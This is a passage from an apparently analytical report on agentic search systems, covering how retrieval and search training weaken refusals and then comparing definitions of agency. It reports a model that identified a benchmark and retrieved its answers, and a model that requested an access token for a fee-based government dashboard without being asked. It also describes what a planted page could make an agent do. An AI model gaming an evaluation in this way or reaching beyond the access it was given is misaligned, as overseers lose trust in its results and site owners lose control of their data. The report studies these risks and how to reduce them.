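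In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could decide whether to search, using GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The table averages refusal rates over the five models on two sets of harmful requests. For the last two columns, the agents had extra instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering.

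| What the model could search | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 1, with safety instructions | Set 2, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 84% | | |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| The web, through one agent framework | 78% | 61% | 86% | 70% |
| The web, through another framework | 83% | 60% | 87% | 75% |

Nearly all of the fall in safety came with access to Wikipedia, and opening up the whole web made little further difference. Yu and colleagues also found that searching more deeply or more accurately didn't change safety much. Together with the results from fixed retrieval, this suggests that giving the model documents causes most of the fall. Neither experiment compared a fixed pipeline with a loop on the same model and documents, so the loop may still contribute.

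Yu and colleagues conclude that safety instructions fail to prevent the decline, but on these averages the instructions recovered between roughly a third and two-thirds of the lost refusals. Retrieval also improved answers to factual questions about Wikipedia topics, raising a Llama model's average quality score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. A designer who tested only answer quality would see this improvement and miss the loss of refusals.

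### Training to search can loosen refusals further

Some of the risk comes from the training that produces search agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them to search much as Search-R1 was trained, with rewards for correct answers to ordinary questions. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, and a 3B Llama model.

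Under normal conditions, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores. A Qwen model asked for help with money laundering refused and searched for the legal consequences instead. The Llama model's results were less reassuring, because with web search it still sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

The difference became much clearer when a simple trigger made the model search before it could refuse. Query safety scores fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. In one example, the original model made one harmless search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches in a row, each about a different part of the request. A loop makes this failure worse because each search can lead to another, and every result gives the model more harmful material to use in its answer.

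Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. A query that closely matches the question usually finds the answer, so training reinforces such queries, but refusing requires a query that steers away from the question. They identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that affected how harmful the queries were, and found that search training gradually shifted it in the direction that made queries more harmful.

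Adding a penalty for this movement brought safety back to its original level within 200 training steps. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy, and it required 0.3% more computation. So learning to search doesn't have to damage safety. These were research models without the safeguards that a commercial product might have.

Other developers build safety into the reward from the start. A different paper, also called *SafeSearch* (2025), trains for both safety and usefulness, scoring each query as well as the final answer. *COMPASS* (2026) argues that scoring only the queries leaves other risky actions hard to pinpoint. This matters more as harnesses offer more tools, because a model can write a harmless query and then do something harmful with the result.

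### Means that nobody anticipated

An agent can also act in unwanted ways without encountering a hostile page or receiving a harmful request. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on two of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the question came from a test, identified the test, and obtained its answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model did this only after a long period of ordinary searching had failed, and one of the two runs processed about 30 million tokens. The model checked one of the answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

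The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed because of technical obstacles. In four cases, it searched for the test instead of the answer and never produced a usable answer.

The Decoder gives rates of 0.87% for a system of several agents and 0.24% for a single agent. These match the counts in the list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, where an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions with several agents and 3 with one, out of 1,266 problems each. The rates therefore seem to cover every unintended solution, including simpler leaks, and not just the two striking cases. Several agents run more searches and so have more chances to come across leaked answers, but counts of 11 and 3 are too small to say much about the difference. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the system still solved eight of them, and its overall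 score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic did not consider this an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search, but it said the case raised concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task. Both positions seem reasonable. The model broke no rule, but there was no rule because nobody had expected the behaviour. Designers give a model control over its next step because they can't foresee every situation, so they also can't list every method they would want to forbid.

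Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the websites involved.

A case that became public later that month fits this description and did begin as a search for information. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported that Claude had obtained data from the US state of Georgia on its own initiative. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), that it had been using the model to collect public data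 for an internal statistics project. The model requested an access token for a dashboard whose contents normally cost a fee, though no one had asked it to.

Anthropic told Wickert and Groves (*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, 2026) that the model had retrieved only aggregate counts and no individual voter records. It is disputed whether the model got around a paywall. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that, according to the secretary of state's office, the information was available on a free public website. On either account, the task was ordinary and the model chose how to reach the data. A fixed pipeline would have returned only what its one search found, if anything.

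### Control and permissions

These harms have different causes, so it helps to separate the model's control over its steps from its permissions, meaning what its tools can read, change or send. According to *Parallax* (2026), the worst outcome for a conversational model is harmful or misleading content, while the worst outcomes for an agent that can execute actions include stolen data and the destruction of important resources. Most of this difference comes from permissions, though *Parallax* presents it as a difference between generative and agentic AI. A fixed pipeline that summarises incoming documents and emails the summary to every customer can do real damage, even though the model never chooses a step.

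The table shows the worst that a planted page could do in four kinds of system.

| | The tools can only read a closed collection | The tools can also act outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's code picks each step | Corrupt the answer | Corrupt the content of actions that the designer scheduled, such as the email to customers |
| The model picks each step | Corrupt the answer, and also misdirect the search, waste searches or end it early | Trigger actions that nobody scheduled, such as sending private files to a stranger |

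The bottom right cell is the most dangerous because the risks combine. Permissions determine which harmful actions are possible, and control lets the text a model reads influence which of them it takes. Weaker refusals can appear in all four cells. An and colleagues found them in a fixed pipeline whose model could only write an answer.

A search agent with read-only access to a closed collection therefore has full control over its next step but few ways to cause harm beyond giving a bad answer, which a person may act on. The collection also needs protection. A company archive may contain emails from outsiders, for instance, and an agent that can read every file could show users documents they have no right to see.

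Searching the open web can cause harm even when the system is "read-only". Each query goes to an outside service, and each page request goes to whoever runs the site, so either could carry private information out of the system. Requests can also have other effects. In the Georgia case, the model only retrieved data, but to do so it requested access from a government website without being told to.

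The BrowseComp case also depended on both factors. Control over its next step allowed the model to give up on the question and look for the test instead. Its tools and the openness of the web determined whether that worked, and it failed in 16 of 18 attempts. The same model searching a closed collection could have tried the same thing, but it would have found no answer key unless someone had put one in the collection.

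Designers can therefore reduce much of the risk without giving up the search loop. They can remove tools that the task doesn't need, keep private data away from agents that search the web, or require approval for anything other than a search. After finding the unintended actions it described in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removed a permission but didn't change the models' freedom to choose their next step.

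## Control over the next step as the test of agency

Many engineers and researchers consider a system an agent to the extent that the model, rather than code its designer wrote beforehand, decides what happens next. Permissions don't matter under this test, so a search agent that can only read a closed archive is as much an agent as one with access to email and the open web.

### Workflows and agents

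The best-known engineering version of this test is in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). It separates workflows, in which prewritten code arranges the calls to models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In a post of the same name, Willison praised the guide for defining the term clearly, because most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone shares their definition.

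The boundary between workflows and agents is unclear in some of Anthropic's examples, where a model makes a real decision about the next step. In one, a model evaluates the results of each round of searching and decides whether to search again. In another, a central model splits a task into parts that nobody defined beforehand. Anthropic still classes both as workflows, presumably because code fixes the pattern around the model's decision.

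*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the model must determine the actions, their order and their number while the system runs. IRCoT would fail this test because its model can end the loop but can't change the order of the steps.

Other versions treat agency as a matter of degree. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* measures it by how much the model's output influences the program's flow. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, adapt this scale and add what people still control at each level:

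| What the model's output does | Name of the level | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect on the program's flow | Simple processor | Everything |
| Chooses between prewritten paths | Router | How each function works |
| Chooses a function and its inputs | Tool call | What the functions do |
| Decides whether to continue, and with what | Multi-step agent | Which functions exist |
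| Writes and runs new code | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

On this scale, Adaptive-RAG has a little agency, because a small language model chooses the route. Mitchell and colleagues, however, speak of more or less autonomous "agents" and leave open whether any of them has agency, because philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons, which AI systems aren't known to have.

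### Who decides, not how many rounds

Tang and colleagues ask who decides the control flow in retrieval. They describe four arrangements that a designer can fix in advance: a single pass, parallel branches, repeated rounds, and splitting a question into parts that the system handles in turn. The last two need a rule for whether to continue. In agentic retrieval, the model decides whether to continue and chooses the next step.

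*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow in its glossary by a feedback loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome, rather than by control, which is Tang and colleagues' test. IRCoT arguably runs such a loop, since each search result shapes the next query.

Tang and colleagues' wording is not entirely consistent, however. In one place, they write that what matters is who makes the decisions. In another, they write that the real difference is whether the model can adjust the search path based on the information it has found so far, which requires feedback as well as control. A model that chooses its own searches but ignores the results would meet the first criterion but not the second.

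### Agency as authority over the system's own design

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, give the most detailed version. They work in control theory, the mathematics of systems such as cruise control that measure something and act to correct it. The controller is the part that turns measurements into actions. Eslami and Yu define agency as authority, while the system is running, over four elements of its design:

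q(t) = {θ(t), α(t), c(t), ζ(t)}

Here θ stands for the controller's parameters, such as how strongly it reacts to an error, and α for which controller is in use. The workflow c is how parts such as estimation and planning connect, and ζ is the goal. A system's agency consists of whichever of these four it changes itself while running. The designer's earlier choices, such as which tools exist, set the boundaries for these changes.

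They define five levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The search examples in this table are illustrations, not theirs.

| Level | What the system can change while it runs | Example in a search system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or only by a predefined switching rule | Search once, then answer |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Keep notes on what it has read |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses | Choose between the web and an archive |
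| 4 | How its parts connect | Add a fact-checking step, or start a second searcher |
| 5 | Its goal | Decide that the user really needs the earlier academy's date, and look for that |

Eslami and Yu put tool use at level 3 and retrieval at level 2, because retrieval adds information without changing the controller's structure. Level 2 seems too high for a single-pass pipeline, because a level 1 controller in their equations can already receive retrieved information. They also state that such information influences decisions but is not one of the four elements.

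Eslami and Yu's treatment of rules is less clear. They place a predefined switching rule at level 1, but their example of level 3 is a system that calls a planning tool when its predicted error exceeds a threshold. FLARE, which uses a probability threshold, could therefore belong at either level. Eslami and Yu most plausibly care whether the decision comes from inside the system as a whole, whereas Tang and colleagues care whether it comes from the model.

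The definition is meant to help engineers keep physical systems stable. Suppose a system switches between controllers while also adjusting their parameters. Eslami and Yu prove that, under certain assumptions, it still settles down if the average time between switches satisfies

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

where γ is the rate at which each controller settles the system by itself, ν limits how far a switch can set it back, and Lρ is the cost of the ongoing adjustment. With invented values of 0.5 per second for γ and 2 for ν, the minimum is 1.4 seconds if the parameters stay fixed. If adjusting them costs 0.25, it doubles to 2.8 seconds. A system that always switches to whichever controller looks best can therefore become unstable by switching too often. A search agent has no physical state to settle, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

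### Agency and autonomy

Eslami and Yu separate agency from autonomy, which they define as operating without outside intervention under a fixed design. A pipeline that answers thousands of questions without human intervention is autonomous in this sense, but it has no agency if it can't change how it works.

Other researchers use "autonomy" and "agency" differently. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses autonomy to mean how a person and a system divide control, review and responsibility, and agency to mean the system's operational reach, including whether its actions can be undone. Agency in this sense is close to permissions, so a read-only search agent would have little of it, however freely it searched. Even Eslami and Yu have used "agency" in another way. With co-authors, they tied it to goals in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025).

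The distinction between agency and autonomy also depends on what counts as the controller. A trained model follows one fixed policy throughout a run. If that policy is the controller, a reason-and-act loop is autonomous without being agentic. If the controller is the current search strategy, the same loop changes controllers whenever the model changes strategy. Asking whether the designer's code or the model chose the step avoids this problem, since the answer doesn't depend on how we describe the model's policy.

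### Tools that compute and display

An older argument about control concerns AI systems much more powerful than search engines. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited exchange of calls and emails, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a powerful AI that would work like Google Maps:

1. Work out what the user wants, and turn that into a way of scoring outcomes.
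2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from the available data.
3. Score each outcome, and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user.

Karnofsky later called such a system a tool. An agent would run the same calculation but carry out the best action instead of reporting it. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky argued in 2012 that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work.

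Jaan Tallinn, a programmer concerned about AI risk, objected that someone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short loop that queries it for the best action and then performs that action. Karnofsky thought this was probably true. The harness around a language model is such a loop, though the model can usually choose from only a limited set of actions.

A search agent doesn't fit neatly as either a tool or an agent. Like a tool, it only reports an answer to its user, but it carries out searches to find that answer. The program Karnofsky described in 2011 worked from a fixed set of data and a fixed list of possible actions. Karnofsky also found warnings about hidden goals sensible only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. The 2011 description doesn't cover a reason-and-act loop, which collects its own data, but it fits a single-pass pipeline much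 better.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that agents would outperform tools even at answering questions. A system already acts when it chooses which inputs to examine, how long to compute and which data to collect, and one that chooses well draws better conclusions from less data and computation.

One of Gwern's examples is active learning, in which a system chooses which examples to have labelled. On a simple problem, this reduces the number of labels needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose a system has to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1, and each label reveals whether one point lies above or below it. Getting within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels if the points are picked at random, but only 10 if each point is the middle of the remaining range. The opera house search likewise fell from 401 queries to 3 because the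 system chose queries after reading results.

Gwern also argues that the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. This assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Real search agents often haven't learned this, as their needless searches show.

Taken literally, Gwern's argument also makes the control test too easy to pass. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism a neural network uses to give more weight to some parts of its input, as a kind of action. The model in a single-pass pipeline uses attention to pick out the useful passages, so it would count as acting too. The test can separate pipelines from loops only if it applies to the system's steps and not to the computation inside the model.

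One reply to Gwern is that such choices are far from full autonomy. A system can pick its own training examples or tune its own settings without posing much danger, and designers can limit its actions. This seems right about most searches, but it is less reassuring about an agent on the open web, where collecting data can itself have side effects, as the Georgia case showed.

Boaz Barak (2023) replies differently in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, accepting that agents are useful and that people will build them, but arguing that most of their intelligence comes from a model trained to predict text. Barak compares that model to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it but has no aims of its own. In the comments, Barak said that prediction accounts for 99.9% of the computation, with fine-tuning and prompting as a thin layer on top. That figure is probably too high now that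 developers use much more reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, a commenter objected that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so.

Even if Barak is right, the share of computation doesn't determine who controls the next step. The same trained model can write one answer in a pipeline or run an eighty-step search, and the two setups may differ by a few lines of code in the harness.

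### Five test systems

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to systems that differ as little as possible. These five systems use the same document collection and retriever, and the first four also use the same model.

- **Single-pass pipeline.** The code searches once with the user's question, and the model answers.
- **Threshold loop.** The code searches again whenever the model's draft looks too uncertain, as in FLARE.
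- **Reason-and-act loop.** The model chooses each query and decides when to answer.
- **Enforced-stop loop.** This is the reason-and-act loop with one added rule. After the model has judged five results in a row useless, the harness lets it do nothing except answer.
- **Random loop.** The harness works as in the reason-and-act loop, but someone has trained the model to ignore what it reads when it picks an action. It gives a probability of 1/10 to each of nine fixed queries and 1/10 to answering.

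The random loop chooses each action a with probability π(a | c) = 1/10, whatever the context c contains, so it makes nine searches on average before it answers.

The control test sorts the five as follows:

| System | What picks the next query | What decides when to stop | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass pipeline | The code | The code | No |
| Threshold loop | The model's draft, which the code edits | The code decides on each search, and the run ends when the model finishes writing | No, though a graded version might give it a low level |
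| Reason-and-act loop | The model | The model | Yes |
| Enforced-stop loop | The model | The model, until five useless results in a row | Yes, with slightly less control |
| Random loop | The model, by chance | The model, by chance | Yes, on a literal reading |

The threshold loop is the hardest to classify. The model's output influences the program's flow, because a low probability triggers a search, and that influence might count as some agency under Hugging Face's definition. But the model isn't offered a search tool and can't request or refuse a search, because the designer's rule determines when one happens. Tang and colleagues therefore seem right to put FLARE among the fixed workflows.

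The bottom two rows are a bigger problem for the test. If the test is read literally, the random loop has more control than the enforced-stop loop, even though the enforced-stop loop is far more likely to find the academy's founding date.

### Random choices

The verdict on the random loop also depends on a trivial detail, which is whether the model or the designer's code makes the random choices. If the designer used a random number generator in the code to choose the searches and had the model write only the final answer, the system would pick its searches in the same way as before but fail the test.

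The obvious fix is to require the model's choices to depend on what it has found, as Tang and colleagues' second wording does. Eslami and Yu's equation for level 3 also makes the choice of tool a function of the available information. Under this requirement, the random loop fails the test no matter where the random choice is made.

The repaired test must be applied to each decision separately, since a model might use results to write its next query but ignore them when deciding whether to stop. Passing it also doesn't show that a system has a purpose. A loop that always searched for the longest word in the latest result would base each query on what it found, but it wouldn't be trying to answer anything. Goal-based definitions of agency address this gap.

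### Limits in the harness

Another objection is that no model fully controls its next step, because the harness always limits it. But if any limit disqualified a system, there would be no agents. In its account of agents, Anthropic recommends stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations.

Control-based definitions generally require only that the model choose among the options it has. Mitchell and colleagues' multi-step agent chooses among functions that people provided, and Eslami and Yu treat the available tools and constraints as fixed before the system starts.

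This works as long as the model has enough options. Suppose each step before the answer is either a search or opening a page. Ignoring the wording of the queries, a limit of T actions, including the answer, allows

2^T − 1

different sequences of steps. A limit of eight allows 255, a limit of two allows three, and a limit of one leaves only an immediate answer. There is no natural point along this range at which agency begins, which favours treating it as a matter of degree.

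A limit on the number of actions also matters only when it changes what the model does. Suppose the limit is eight and the model answers after five actions. If it would have done the same without the limit, the harness had no effect on when that run ended. But if the model would otherwise have kept searching, the harness determined when it stopped. Two products with the same limit can therefore give their models very different amounts of control.

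### Less control, more response to evidence

A search loop as a whole can also become more responsive to evidence when its model has less control over when to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that only a rule enforced by the harness made every tested model's stopping follow its own judgments.

A defender of the control test could reply that a system can be an agent without being competent, just as a researcher who keeps searching a useless archive still decides to search it. This is fair, but it means the test can't show whether a system adapts, which is much of what people expect from an agent.

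The result of the test also depends on whose control it measures. The enforced rule reduces agency if the test measures the model's control. If it measures the whole system's control, as Eslami and Yu's framework suggests, agency may stay the same, because the rule moves a decision from one part of the system to another. The model's control is more informative for a designer who wants to know how much of the system's behaviour they can predict from the code. A user deals with the whole system and may not care which part made the decision.

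### Identical transcripts

A pipeline and a loop can leave the same record. Suppose a search with the user's exact question returns a page that names Utzon, the academy and 1754. The single-pass pipeline answers 1754. The reason-and-act loop might make the same search, find everything it needs and also answer 1754. Even the random loop makes only that search and then stops in one run out of a hundred, if the user's question is one of its nine queries.

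The agent in the Taiwanese history study often searched only once, and in those runs its sequence of steps looked like that of a single-pass pipeline.

The systems differ in what they would have done if the search had returned something else. *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024) illustrates this with three small programs that move towards food on a screen. At first they behave identically. When the user moves the food, one program still goes to the right, wherever the food is. When the user adds a wall, a second program, which simply heads for the food, does worse than the third, which can plan a way around the wall.

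A similar test for search systems would be to replace the useful page with the one about Peter Hall. The single-pass pipeline would still answer immediately, perhaps with the founding date of the University of Sydney. The reason-and-act loop might look for the original architect. The random loop would choose its next action with the same probabilities as before.

An experimenter would have to run each system many times with each page and compare how often it takes each next step. One changed run wouldn't be enough, because models can take different paths even with the same results. The random loop varies the most, yet it doesn't respond to anything.

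Even then, changing the results tests only for feedback, because the threshold loop would also behave differently if the page about Hall made the model less certain of its draft. To test for control, the experimenter could keep the results the same and instruct the model to answer after one search. A reason-and-act loop would stop if its model followed the instruction, but the threshold loop's code would still search whenever a probability fell too low.

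Logs alone therefore can't show whether a product is an agent in this sense. The harness's code shows which decisions the model is allowed to make, and experiments that change the search results show whether the model uses that evidence to make them.

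## Other tests of agency applied to the same systems

The random loop passes a literal version of the control test even though nothing it reads affects its next step. Definitions from AI safety research and philosophy require something else, such as adaptation, a model of outcomes, a goal or a reason. They classify the five test systems differently, and some can classify the same system either way, depending on whether its designer counts as part of it.

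### When actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

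Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that learns of the change and starts heading left has adapted. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

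The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for example through repeated trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese only after the mouse has settled on its policy, the mouse's failure to adapt is not evidence about whether it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues also test whether the mouse moves in order to get the cheese. The experimenter changes the setup so that nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse was moving to get the cheese, it should no longer respond to where the cheese is.

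For a search system, the experimenter could make the search tool match only exact names and say so in the tool's description. A system that chooses queries for the results they produce would shorten "Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts architecture school history" to the name of the academy. If the experimenter then made the tool return the same page for every query, and said so in the description, the system would no longer have a reason to keep its queries short.

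The single-pass pipeline would send the user's question unchanged in both cases. The threshold loop would still build queries from drafts by the same rule, and the random loop would keep its ten probabilities. The reason-and-act loop would pass if its model took the new description into account.

Real search loops may pass a test of agency on some decisions and fail it on others. In Zhang and colleagues' replanning experiment, Qwen3-32B usually switched to a second search tool when its main one failed, but when it had no second tool, it mostly kept searching the failing source.

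Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies an agent's decisions and goals correctly, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Search models don't, so a system that fails to respond to a change may not be an agent, or it may only have made a mistake.

### Adapting during a run or through training

Kenton and colleagues don't count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater started cooling the room instead of warming it. They also exclude most policies that developers train by reinforcement learning and then freeze, since such a policy would change only if someone retrained it. They do count the training process, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

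Search-R1's parameters also stay fixed after training, so on a strict reading its training process is an agent and the finished model isn't. However, a language model, unlike a thermostat, can read that its actions now have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people this in words. It is equally easy to tell a language model.

If the model then searches differently, whether it has a new policy depends on what counts as the policy, much as Eslami and Yu's definition depends on what counts as the controller. If each search counts as a separate episode, the model can adapt from one to the next. That reading is more useful for predicting the next query.

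### Whether the designer is the agent

Suppose a designer tests a single-pass pipeline, finds that the five passages it retrieves often lack the evidence, and raises the number to eight. With a different document collection, the designer would have chosen a different number. The designer and the pipeline therefore adapt as a combined system, although the pipeline alone does not.

Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result. They say that a thermostat, taken together with the process that created it, is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a different heater. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

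Counting the designer as part of the system seems to make almost every well-designed tool part of an agent. This does little harm as long as only the combination is called an agent, not the tool itself. Including the designer helps explain why a pipeline suits its users, but it doesn't help predict what the pipeline will do when a search fails unattended. Automatic tuning is harder to classify. If a program adjusts the number of retrieved passages every night, the pipeline and the program together adapt from day to day, although nothing adapts within a single run.

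*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of agency that depends on whether someone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world. How the machine was made doesn't matter, so two identical machines get the same verdict. However, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing that world.

The random loop still fails the test when its creation process is included, because someone trained its model to ignore search results and would presumably have done the same if the search tool had worked differently. In the enforced-stop loop, the rule that ends the search after five useless results works like a thermostat. It applies even if the source is about to recover, and only a designer can change the number.

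### Predicting what a query will return

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions toward an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour so that it still does at least as well at the objective.

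The system doesn't have to choose its own objective. Each condition comes in degrees, with three levels for the outcome model. The search examples in this table are this report's own illustrations.

| Level | What the system represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Which things go together | Pages about Utzon often mention the academy. |
| Intervention | What an action would do | A search for "Utzon education" would return his biography. |
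| Counterfactual | What a different action would have done | Without Utzon's name, the last query would have found the academy's page. |

Miehling and colleagues say that a thermostat has no outcome model, while a language model's is based on association, a self-driving car's on intervention and a human's on counterfactuals. They add that a whole system can have more functional agency than its parts, because a language model gets feedback from tools and other agents that it wouldn't otherwise have.

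The threshold loop is much like the thermostat, because a fixed threshold triggers a fixed response and the expectation that searching will help exists only in the design. The random loop fails the first condition because it doesn't choose its searches to serve any objective.

The reason-and-act loop is harder to grade. A sensible query doesn't show that the model predicted its outcome, because the model could have learned that such queries usually work without representing why. A written thought such as "this should find the founding date" could also be a habit rather than a prediction.

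In a better test, the experimenter would ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, to predict what each of several possible queries would return, then run them all and check the predictions. If the predictions are good and the model tends to choose the query with the best predicted result, it probably has a useful outcome model. In that case, changing how the tool works should change both its predictions and its choices.

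*From Prediction to Self* (2026) applies a related measure, called agency gain, to very small neural networks. Two predictors forecast the same thing, but only one is given the system's action. The gap between their errors measures how much information about the action improves the forecast.

Suppose half of a system's queries name the academy and retrieve its founding date 90% of the time, while the other half retrieve it 10% of the time. A predictor without access to the query can do no better than assign a 50% chance of success each time, for an average log error of 0.693. A predictor with access to the query has an average error of 0.325, so the gain is 0.368. If the system always sent the same query, the gain would be zero. Training the small networks directly to increase the gain made them settle on one action, which eliminated the gain.

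The gain alone doesn't show that the system uses predictions. An outside observer would also predict the random loop's results better by knowing its queries, because those queries affect what comes back. The experimenter therefore has to test the model's own predictions and check whether its choices depend on them.

Researchers can also look for predictions inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20B move through simple mazes written as text. They could decode several of the model's planned moves from its internal activity, as well as a rough map showing its position and the goal.

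A similar study of a search agent could look for signs that the agent forecasts a query's results before running it. This would probably be harder, because a search agent sees only what its queries return. Arghal and colleagues chose mazes that the model could see in full, partly because language models did badly when they could see only part of a maze.

Miehling and colleagues' grade for language models may be too low for current search agents. They based it partly on studies from 2023 in which models confused correlation with causation. Reinforcement learning now trains models on the results of their own searches, which gives them at least an opportunity to learn what effects their queries have. But the reward can also teach a habit that fails when the search tool changes, so success on ordinary questions isn't enough to show that a model has learned those effects.

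### Behaviour that a goal predicts

Another approach is to treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (2018) calculates the probability that a system is better described as an agent pursuing a goal than as a device responding mechanically. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a score. For a single decision, it is

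E[log p(a)] − log(1/n)

where n is the number of options, a is the option the system picks, and E is the average over its choices. The probability p(a) comes from a model of something that pursues the goal with a certain reliability:

p(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here U(a) is how well option a serves the goal on average, and β is the reliability. The calculation uses whichever β predicts the system's behaviour best. The score is how much assuming the goal improves on a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

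In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

The same calculation works for search choices. Suppose a system has ten options at some step and one of them is useful. In the last row, the question is different, and nine of the ten are useful.

| How the system chooses | Score |
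|---|---|
| Always picks the useful option | 2.30 |
| Picks the useful option 80% of the time | 1.36 |
| Picks at random | 0 |
| Always picks a useful option, when nine of the ten are useful | 0.11 |

A good reason-and-act loop might score around 1.36 at such a step, while the random loop scores zero. The last row shows that easy questions provide little evidence of a goal, because almost any system would do well on them. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid, where the score for an optimal policy fell as the target area grew.

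The single-pass pipeline can get either extreme score with the same code. It scores 2.30 if the user's own question is always the best of the ten possible queries, and zero if the best query varies and the user's wording is right only one time in ten. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier behavioural measure, which considers only what a system actually does and so could count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

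The score also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and acting against it. In the experiment with a failing search tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 went on to answer only one of 284 questions after five useless results in a row, although answering was the better choice. If each question counts as one choice between answering and continuing to search, Haiku scores 0.67 for the goal of answering when the source has failed. A model that always answered would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for a system that does worse than chance, which would give Haiku −0.67.

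The goal also has to concern something other than the system's own output. If goals can be defined freely enough, any deterministic system counts as perfectly goal-directed toward producing the text it writes. A test of a search agent should therefore score the documents it finds, not the queries it sends.

### Which goal, and how precisely

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random does as well as any other strategy, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants cheese. Similarly, if the academy's page isn't in the collection, even a determined search for it scores zero.

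Goals can also be more or less specific. A search agent might be trying to find the founding year, to find it in a source it can cite, or to find it in as few searches as possible. Its behaviour on most questions would fit all three.

Arghal and colleagues' mazes show how hard it can be to infer a model's goals from its behavior. When they put a key in a maze with no door to unlock, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. This could mean that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that it had learned that keys in puzzles are usually useful.

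Rajcic and Søgaard's other main concern is that agents respond to one another. Two mice that want the same cheese each have to predict the other's move, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Search agents face a similar problem on the open web, where people write pages to influence the agents.

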